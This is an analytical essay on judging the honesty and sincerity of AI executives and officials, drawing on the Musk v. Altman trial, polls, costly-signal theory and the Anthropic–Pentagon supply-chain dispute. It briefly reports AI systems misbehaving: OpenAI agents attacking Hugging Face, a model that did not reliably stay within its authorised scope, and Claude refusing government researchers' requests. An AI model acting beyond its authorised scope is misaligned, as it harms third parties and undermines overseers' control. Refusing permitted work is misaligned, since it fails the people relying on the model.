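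The staff letter shows even less about Altman's honesty. Sutskever had sent his memo to the three directors as a disappearing email and remembered showing it to no one else at OpenAI, except probably Murati. Most signers of the letter could not have read the memo's accusations, and many owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced the review's finding that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It published only a summary, so outsiders could not examine the evidence behind that judgement.

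### What the New Yorker added

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial opened, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than 100 people about Altman. In the WNYC Studios interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found an accumulation of smaller episodes rather than a single conclusive piece of evidence. Farrow said most of their sources felt they could not rely on what Altman told them.

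Farrow and Marantz's reporting is useful because it extends well beyond the four witnesses. They also spoke to many of Altman's defenders and put their findings to Altman in more than a dozen conversations. He acknowledged having had some problems of this kind, linked them to a wish to please people, and said he had changed over time. Such an admission is more informative than a denial because it goes against the speaker's interest.

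The investigation overlaps with the trial, however. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Sutskever's memo also came up at the trial, so counting it in both places would count the same evidence twice. Molo also tried to bring up the New Yorker article when he cross-examined Altman, according to Tech Brew. Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, a direct competitor that he now runs. The other sources did not speak under oath, and nobody could cross-examine them.

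Some of the episodes are trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman had claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said that it was probably a joke. Even many such stories would be weak evidence of how he would handle a dangerous model. The more relevant allegation is that he misled directors and executives about the safety testing a product needed, and the evidence on that point comes from the few people who were there.

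### Altman's reply and the witnesses on his side

Altman denied the accusations throughout the trial. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", said that the board had dismissed him because of miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board". *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that when Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he replied that he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not.

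A general denial is very weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people would make it too. A specific answer that others can check is much more useful. For example, Molo challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. Financial records can show what he owned, and a transcript shows what he told the senators. Readers can then judge for themselves whether the omission misled the senators. Altman also said, more generally, that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright and had sent a note setting out his conflicts before the board updated its conflicts policy.

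Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all his direct dealings with him. This is first-hand testimony under oath, and Achiam's job is no reason to dismiss it. But the central complaint is that Altman told different people different things, and someone who heard only one version would have had no reason to suspect him. If a dishonest leader misled one colleague in five (an invented figure), the other four could truthfully say what Achiam said. His statement would then multiply the odds that Altman is honest by about 1.25. Because lawyers choose their witnesses, even several such statements in court would be weaker evidence than the same statements from twenty colleagues picked at random, which would be powerful evidence of honesty.

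A kinder reading of the whole record is that Altman hates conflict and may let each of two rivals believe he agrees with them, without deciding to deceive anyone. Farrow leans towards something like this view. It would make Altman less blameworthy, but a board that needs accurate information about a safety test would be served almost as badly as by deliberate lying.

### Musk's interest and the verdict

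Musk had a great deal to gain because his own AI company, xAI, competes with OpenAI. He was asking the court to remove Altman, undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to its charitable arm. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was angry because his co-founders had refused to give him control. A jury's finding that he defrauded Twitter's shareholders in 2022 also hurts his credibility. The judge upheld the verdict in July 2026, and Musk has appealed, arguing that the shareholders failed to prove that his post caused their losses (*Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict*, 2026).

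All of this is a good reason to discount what Musk says about Altman. It is a weaker reason to discount Murati, who was not suing anyone, or messages from 2022. Musk's interest mainly affected which evidence the public saw, because his lawyers searched the files for whatever would hurt Altman. Observers should therefore assume that they have seen close to the worst of the record, and none of the many ordinary occasions when Altman told the truth.

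On 18 May 2026 the jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Jurors were instructed on the verdict form to stop once they had decided that the deadline had passed, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. They therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody asked them to rule on Altman's honesty. The verdict doesn't show that Altman told the truth, and Musk's loss is not a reason to dismiss the testimony.

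California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hid information from the public. Altman said in November that he disagreed with that description but conceded that the incident had been a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). His concession is fairly reliable because it was against his interest. The allegation that OpenAI hid information remains unproven until somebody produces documents.

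For now, the evidence counts against Altman's honesty, mainly when colleagues or directors have to rely on his account of something they cannot see. A board is in that position whenever it decides on a release based on what the chief executive reports. The testimony provides little evidence about his competence, and it does not prove that he would hide a dangerous test result.

### Leaders whom nobody has sued

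The public has read complaints about Altman from his colleagues, but that alone doesn't show he is less honest than the heads of other labs, because most chief executives never have former deputies testify about them.

A clean record is stronger evidence that a leader is honest if someone has searched hard for damaging testimony. In an invented example, an observer thinks a leader is 50 percent likely to be honest, and 95 percent of honest leaders have no damaging testimony against them. If nobody has ever forced the company to open its files, perhaps 80 percent of dishonest leaders would look equally clean, so a clean record would raise the chance that the leader is honest to only 54 percent. If lawyers in a lawsuit had examined the files and questioned the staff, perhaps only 20 percent of dishonest leaders would still look clean, and the same record would raise the chance to 83 percent.

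As in the audits of promises, published proof should come first. An observer can then list the testimony about Altman beside it, and treat the content of any missing testimony about Amodei, Sundar Pichai or anyone else as unknown.

### When an official gives a false answer

On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and then added, "Not wittingly." His answer was false, as became clear in June when the *Guardian* published a secret court order leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The order required the telephone company Verizon to give the agency records of its customers' calls.

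His explanations changed. A few days after the leak, he told NBC that he had answered in the "least untruthful" manner he could. Later that month he wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee that his answer had been clearly erroneous and apologised. He said he had been thinking of a different programme, which collected the content of foreigners' communications, and had not thought of the one that collected phone records. The first explanation suggests that he was protecting a secret, and the second that he had made a mistake, so it is hard to accept both in full.

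Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before the hearing and gave him a chance to correct his answer afterward. Clapper's lawyer, Robert Litt, said that the director had not had time to review the question and was caught unprepared. No prosecutor charged Clapper. The public record cannot establish what he was thinking, but it shows that he left a false answer publicly uncorrected for almost three months, until a leak exposed it.

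The usual tests would have misled an outsider deciding whether to believe Clapper's testimony to Congress in March 2013. He was well placed to know the facts, and lying to Congress is a crime even for a witness who is not under oath. Nobody contradicted him, but Wyden and others who knew his testimony was false could not do so without revealing classified information. The silence of informed people is weak support for a leader's claim even when they are free to speak, and it is no support when the law forbids them to.

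Executives can also restrict what their staff may reveal, but they cannot classify it. In Altman's case, a private litigant forced the release of memos and put former colleagues under oath. The document that showed Clapper's answer was false came from someone the government then charged with espionage. For that reason alone, when the visible evidence against an official and an executive is similar, more may remain hidden about the official.

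### The mayors and the coin

One famous case cannot show how honest politicians are in general. In *Eliciting Preferences for Truth-Telling in a Survey of Politicians* (2020), Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego tested the honesty of 816 Spanish mayors. They first asked the mayors how much they wanted a detailed report of the survey's results. At the end of the survey, they asked each mayor to toss a coin in private and say how it had landed. Only mayors who answered "heads" would get the report.

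A fair coin lands heads half the time, but about 68 percent of the mayors reported heads. If x is the share of mayors who would claim heads however the coin landed, then:

0.5 + 0.5 × x = 0.68

so x is about 0.36. More than a third of the mayors who saw tails apparently lied to get a report on a survey.

Nobody can tell which mayors lied. A mayor who reported tails was almost certainly honest, because a liar had no reason to report tails. There was about a 26 percent chance (0.18 ÷ 0.68) that a mayor who reported heads had lied. As with promises, we learn more from an answer that goes against the speaker's interest.

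Janezic and Gallego also found that members of Spain's two largest parties lied more than other mayors, and that mayors who reported heads were more likely to win re-election. They suggest that dishonesty may help politicians stay in office, though other differences between the mayors could explain part of the link. If they are right, voters are a weaker check on honesty than we might hope.

The lie was tiny and harmed nobody, so the result may not carry over to a minister who knows that a model is dangerous. It also does not show that politicians are worse than executives, because the heads of AI labs have not taken the same test. In another coin experiment, Johannes Abeler and colleagues telephoned ordinary Germans, paid them according to the result they reported, and found no sign of lying. But the two experiments differ in country, reward and method, so the mayors' result is best used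 as a reason not to assume from the start that elected leaders are honest.

### What opinion polls can and cannot show

Polls measure how much people trust a leader. Even a very large poll cannot show whether the leader deserves that trust, because people who have read the same headlines do not provide independent evidence.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a survey of American adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of those surveyed, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The questions concern different tasks, so the eight-point gap does not show that the public trusts companies more than the government.

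To regulate effectively, the government has to control what other people do, which requires expertise, staff and agreement in Congress, whereas a company developing AI responsibly has to control its own conduct. Someone could therefore believe that officials are honest and well-meaning and still expect them to regulate badly. Neither question covers who should decide when officials and companies disagree. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26 percent had little confidence in either (67 + 59 − 100), and the survey does not show which they would choose if they had to.

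The party figures are a further warning:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans and those leaning Republican | Democrats and those leaning Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
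| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Democrats' doubts about the government rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by 9, following the usual partisan pattern. Views of the companies shifted the same way. Republicans became more confident in them and Democrats less confident, so the overall figure did not change.

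Pew also carried out its survey in February, before the June order on new models, the Hugging Face attack and the Accord, so its figures don't measure what the public thinks of how either side handled them.

Small differences in wording can change a poll's results considerably. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Among Americans, 44 percent expressed trust and 47 percent distrust. Doubters outnumbered those expressing trust by much more in Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, which offered degrees of confidence as answers instead. Some opinions may have changed between surveys, but doubts are unlikely to have fallen so far in 2025 and then returned within a year.

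The international results also show that trust can have little to do with legal protection. In India, 89 percent of respondents trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, although it had no law dedicated to AI. In Greece, where the European Union's AI Act applies, only 22 percent did. Greeks had reasons to doubt their government well before AI, and their answers probably reflect those reasons more than any view of the Act.

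Readers should also check who paid for a poll. Anthropic has surveyed about 52,000 Americans about AI. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. Anthropic sells AI and lobbies over the laws that govern it, so it has an interest in which questions appear and which answers get attention. Readers need not reject the survey for this reason, but they should read the full questionnaire and give more weight to any result that is awkward for the company.

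Polls are more useful when they cover one decision. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans whether the government should ever use AI to determine the target of a military strike. Forty-eight percent said never, 24 percent said the government should allow it, and the rest were unsure. Given these results, officials could not claim broad public consent for such a system, though the poll does not show whether they would use it carefully.

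Altman said in November that American scepticism of powerful people, and of the technology industry in particular, was probably healthy in some ways but had gone a little too far, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*. The polls cannot show whether this scepticism is excessive.

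## Reading leaders' interests and the actions that cost them something

Few AI executives or officials have had to answer questions about their honesty under oath, but anyone can look up much of what they stand to gain. Knowing those interests helps us recognise which of a leader's actions involve a real sacrifice.

### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion. The offer price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC. At that valuation, a 1 percent change in the share price changes shareholders' wealth by about $20 billion, and some of those shareholders decide whether to delay a model. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for several months after a listing, so a costly delay would hurt executives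 most if it came just before they could sell. A listing also gives executives a reason to be careful, because shareholders can sue over false statements.

Labs have also promised to spend money they have not yet earned. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with many of the payments spread over years to come. Revenue has to keep growing to cover them. A lab that slows down alone also risks losing its customers and best researchers to a rival. But an accident bad enough to bring lawsuits or a shutdown could ruin the company.

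Politicians have their own reasons to favour speed. A slowdown would hurt investment and share prices within months, while politicians win no votes for preventing a disaster that voters never see. Trump cannot stand again, but his party faces the voters in 2028. Generals want the best available models, and officials fear that China will get them first. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", Axios reported. Governments also depend on the companies they are supposed to restrain. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, so an official who shuts down a lab may take away a tool their colleagues use.

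In July 2026 several executives published plans for handling powerful AI, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* summarises. The last column of this table is an inference from each company's business:

| Executive | Proposal | How it could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded body, under federal oversight, that tests models before release | Big companies can afford the tests more easily than small ones |
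| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Support for open models, which anyone can download and modify | More developers running their own models need more chips |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Compulsory safety tests, and tighter controls on chips and on copying models' abilities | Chinese labs that give away rival models would fall behind |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Powerful AI for everybody, so that a few companies and governments don't control it | Meta already has billions of users to offer it to |

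Every proposal suits the company of the person who made it. That doesn't make any of the proposals wrong, since people often join or found a company because they already hold its views. But an observer learns very little about Huang's sincerity when he praises a policy that would help his company sell more chips.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development. Many of them probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, which makes their concern more credible, although each person risked little by signing with so many others. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. He wants the government to control the tools and decide whether to use them, which would take some power away from him but would also spare him from having to stop alone.

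### Actions that are hard to fake

Promises that leaders can break without consequence prove little, so leaders who want to be believed have to send costly signals. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. The paper applies to AI four ways of making signals costly that the political scientist Kai Quek described in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), which is about conflict between states.

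For judging a leader, the price also has to be one that a sincere leader would pay and an insincere one would not. In an invented example, two chief executives could each delay a model to fix a safety problem. Being believed to care about safety is worth $5 billion to either of them, through friendlier regulators and more loyal staff. The sincere one also values the harm avoided at $3 billion. If the delay costs C billion dollars in sales, then:

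- the insincere executive delays if C < 5
- the sincere executive delays if C < 5 + 3 = 8

The delay therefore distinguishes a sincere executive from an insincere one only if it costs between $5 billion and $8 billion. If it costs $2 billion, both will delay and observers learn nothing. If it costs $10 billion, neither will, so refusing to delay would not show that an executive is insincere. An action can be very expensive and still be poor evidence of sincerity if the reward for being believed is even larger.

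Imbrie and colleagues distinguish four types of costly signal by when the sender pays. The 2026 examples are additions to theirs:

| Type | When the leader pays | AI example from Imbrie and colleagues | Possible example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if the leader breaks a public commitment | Public promises to test and evaluate models | Amodei's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic |
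| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Large investments in testing facilities | The training time OpenAI lost during its pauses |
| Instalment costs | In the future, a bit at a time | Tools that keep account of how data centres use AI chips | Keeping those evaluators at Anthropic year after year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset them | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public |

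A public commitment constrains a leader only if someone will punish them for breaking it. A sacrifice a leader has already made shows what they were willing to give up, but it doesn't restrain them afterwards. If a leader promises to make sacrifices over time, someone has to check that they keep making them.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at cyberattacks. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that the company published a 244-page account of the model's tests and gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up sales, but exclusivity can also make a product more desirable, and by June some customers were using a successor, Mythos 5. The company's permanent loss was probably much smaller than it seemed in April.

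Toner was on OpenAI's board when *Decoding Intentions* came out, and Sutskever thought the paper inappropriate for a director. One of its case studies credits Anthropic with restraint for holding back the first Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. A sceptic could answer that a small company may have needed more time. *Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that audiences can misread a signal or see one that nobody meant to send.

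### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. A smaller incident led to an 11-day pause in September. Late that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

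An insincere executive would very likely have paused in August too. The attack on Hugging Face was public, and a second one could have driven away OpenAI's business customers and led to the regulation that much of the industry opposes. If, to use invented figures, 95 percent of sincere executives and 80 percent of insincere ones would pause in that position, the pause multiplies the odds that an executive is sincere by only about 1.2.

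The September pause is somewhat better evidence because the incident was less serious and the pause also covered the company's internal use of the models, which its researchers rely on. But the pause lasted only 11 days, or 3 percent of a year.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than either pause, since the problem came up in OpenAI's own tests and the company could have released the model anyway. A cynic would reply that customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI was only holding back a faulty product. Marketing is an unlikely motive if the story leaked to the Journal against OpenAI's wishes, but if OpenAI offered the story, it may have wanted credit for its caution.

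OpenAI could help outsiders choose between these readings by publishing the conditions it had set for restarting, with proof that it wrote them before the restart. It could also disclose whether it used the chips for other profitable work during the pause. If it later releases GPT-6.1 Astra, the test results should show what changed. The best evidence would be a pause that nobody outside the company had reason to demand, at a time when a competitor was about to launch.

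### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry must slow its improvement of the most powerful models. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. He also wanted the labs to coordinate their pace and governments to cooperate. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he thought the higher forms of global agreement were unlikely and accepted that democracies could slow down only so far while they felt they had to stay ahead of China.

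Most of the essay cost Anthropic little. A call for everyone to slow down has no price until the others agree, and a chief executive who expects them to refuse can make it safely. The offer to evaluators is different, because people with an employee's access may find things the company would rather hide. Each of the usual explanations for the essay leads us to expect different evidence:

| Reading | Why it is plausible | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
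|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and Anthropic was about to sell shares | Documents for investors play down the danger | Those documents repeat the warning and admit that slowing down would reduce revenue |
| Shutting out competitors | Tests and inspections are a heavier burden on small labs | Anthropic backs only rules that it already meets | It lobbies for limits that would bind the largest labs first |
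| Yielding to pressure | A researcher had just resigned in protest, and lab employees had signed a petition | The evaluators' access shrinks once attention fades | Amodei had argued for the same measures before the pressure began |
| Sincere alarm | Others at Anthropic express the same fear | Evaluators publish findings that embarrass the company, or it slows down while it is ahead | It speeds up whenever a rival does |

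The pure marketing explanation is hard to reconcile with statements by some of Anthropic's own staff, which a company would be unlikely to want its customers to read. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned days before the essay, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. The fear at Anthropic is probably real, but that does not show that its leaders would give up their position to act on it.

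Pressure may explain the timing better than the content. Amodei had called for compulsory safety tests in July, well before Coxon resigned, and has written about AI's dangers for years. Permanent access for the evaluators seems to be the main new commitment.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power are also a costly signal, but they suggest the opposite of what the essay says. A company that expected the frontier to slow down soon would hesitate to commit up to $517 billion to chips and data centres. In Amodei's defence, Anthropic can also use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, and a lab without them would have little influence on other labs. If Anthropic slowed down despite these commitments, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than anything in the essay.

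Altman said he agreed and committed OpenAI to the same access for evaluators. His promise is weaker evidence than Amodei's, though similarly worded, because refusing would have looked bad once Amodei had made the offer. OpenAI's lobbying is a better test of Altman's sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, says OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If Bores is right, OpenAI opposed mandatory audits while welcoming evaluators it can choose. The company could respond by publishing the amendments it requested.

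Musk wrote "Dario is right", which committed xAI to nothing. Slowing frontier development also gives any lab that is behind a chance to catch up, so he might have welcomed the proposal whatever he thought of the danger.

### Trump's refusal to slow down

The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. That vow fits his interests in growth, military power and beating China so well that we would expect it whether he had weighed the risks carefully or ignored them.

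A cynical reading is that Trump was doing what the AI companies wanted. Huang and Zuckerberg had argued for spreading AI widely, and investors in all the companies had reasons to dislike a slowdown. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly asked for a slower pace, so he was at least not following their stated wishes. He may also simply believe, as Bessent does, that China would not stop.

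A better test of that belief is what the administration gives up for it. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are among its more powerful, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. Someone who thinks nothing else matters if China pulls ahead would probably turn that money down. The administration defended such sales by saying that they support American jobs and keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. That policy is coherent if winning the race is one interest to weigh against others, but Bessent described it as overriding.

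The government has sometimes put other goals ahead of speed. Its June order on foreign access to Anthropic's models took two leading American products off the market for nineteen days. The administration could test whether China would refuse to pause by offering Beijing a limit that both sides can verify and publishing Beijing's reply.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon each had to decide, under a deadline, how much to give up for their stated beliefs. A lawsuit then made their private emails public. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

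The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using a special version of Claude since March 2025. The terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

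When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on the use of Claude, the company agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on killing without human involvement and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill without a human, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
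| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude |
| 9 January 2026 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out; Hegseth bans military contractors from any business with the company |
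| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures in her case |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the government, by two votes to one |
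| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court that there were two lawsuits because the designations rest on separate laws. The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition, that the government had denied it a fair process, and that the measures were unlawful retaliation for publicly criticising the government. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

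The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and held that this law does not require a hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges cited an occasion when Claude refused to answer a government agency's researchers. They also accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude because the company trains it and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malice.

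The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the laws differ. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because Lin found unconstitutional retaliation and the appeals court rejected that claim. In April the appeals judges had said Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin gave more weight to the fact that Anthropic had aired the disagreement in public.

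The designation upheld in Washington remains in force. On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

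### Who should set military limits

The case for the government starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or put conditions on vital technology creates a danger even if it never intends sabotage. Commanders under fire also would not want to wait for a supplier's approval. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the military would have had to call the company in real time to get one.

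Another company could set limits that people who like Anthropic's two limits would hate. In 2022 Musk, a businessman, had influence over the course of a war when he declined, rightly or wrongly, a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

The case for the supplier is that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic knows better than its customers how Claude fails, and it disclosed its limits in advance. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). An "all lawful uses" standard would also let officials who often interpret the law in secret set the limits. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both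 parties warned that companies will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a supply-risk designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

Both sides can be right about most of this. The government should decide how the armed forces fight, and it can do so by buying from another supplier. A supplier that refuses a use should accept losing the contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. The two cases don't settle whether the government may also cut the supplier off from other customers. The government's argument is strongest when no adequate substitute exists, because one company's refusal then determines what the military can do. But Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors.

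### How far to believe each side

Anthropic's refusal is the most convincing costly signal among these cases. Hegseth had stated the penalty and the deadline, so Amodei knew roughly what he was risking. The company later told the court that the full measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". An executive who had adopted the limits for show would probably have signed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 percent of sincere executives would have refused but only 10 percent of insincere ones. The refusal then multiplies the odds that Amodei was sincere by 6.

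Some facts make the refusal less impressive. The estimates of lost revenue come from Anthropic, which wanted to persuade the court that the harm was serious, and the share sale in November shows that the company survived comfortably. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity, and a public stand against mass surveillance may well have won it customers and recruits. It may also have feared losing staff if it signed. The refusal is also evidence only about these two limits. Anthropic's new policy, which dropped its earlier pledge to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. People can rely more on the limits Anthropic has accepted losses to keep than on its promises in general.

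The Pentagon's explanations are less credible than its threats, because officials who feared sabotage would hardly have acted as they did. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a security risk or to invoke a law that would treat it as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael called the company hostile and an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's newest model.

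The narrower worry that Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment is more believable, and the appeals court found it reasonable. But the judges deferred to Hegseth on national security, so their ruling does not establish that this worry was his real motive.

Michael's later statements also need checking against the documents. Freedom Bunker reports that he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two restrictions. Michael may have been describing terms that Anthropic had offered to give up, or its standard terms for other customers.

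Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's two limits on these uses, and refusing such an easy promise usually counts against whoever refuses. The innocent explanation is that the Pentagon did not want any supplier to set a precedent. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and in a leaked memo Amodei dismissed that deal's reported safeguards as "safety theater". He is a competitor, so his memo is weak evidence. The full text of OpenAI's contract would be much better evidence. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI binding limits like the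 ones it refused Anthropic, it can't have refused Anthropic to avoid setting a precedent.

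## Testing the checks on company leaders

Anthropic lost business because Amodei took a stand against the Pentagon, but an executive who accepts losses for one principle can still make a bad decision about a model. The outcome then depends on whether anyone else can intervene.

### Four tests for a check

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control by what a person can actually do. Their definition supplies four tests for anybody whose job is to restrain a lab's leaders:

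- Can they see a serious problem?
- Can they challenge the decision before the leader carries it out?
- Can they stop it while stopping still makes a difference?
- Do they suffer if they fail to act?

Any company can claim that its board passes the test. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also ask for a named person who holds the power, the date it took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested. They most value the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. The number of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops may mean vigilant supervision or careless work beforehand. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they would gain if labs took their advice.

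A check has to pass the first three tests in sequence, so it is weaker than its result on any single test suggests. Suppose a safety committee sees 90 percent of serious problems, challenges 90 percent of those it sees, and stops 80 percent of those it challenges in time (all invented figures). It prevents 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 percent, of the harm. In the earlier example, where the leader had a 0.75 chance of honouring the trust and the possible loss was nine times the gain, a check had to prevent more than two-thirds of the harm, so this committee falls just short even though it is better than most.

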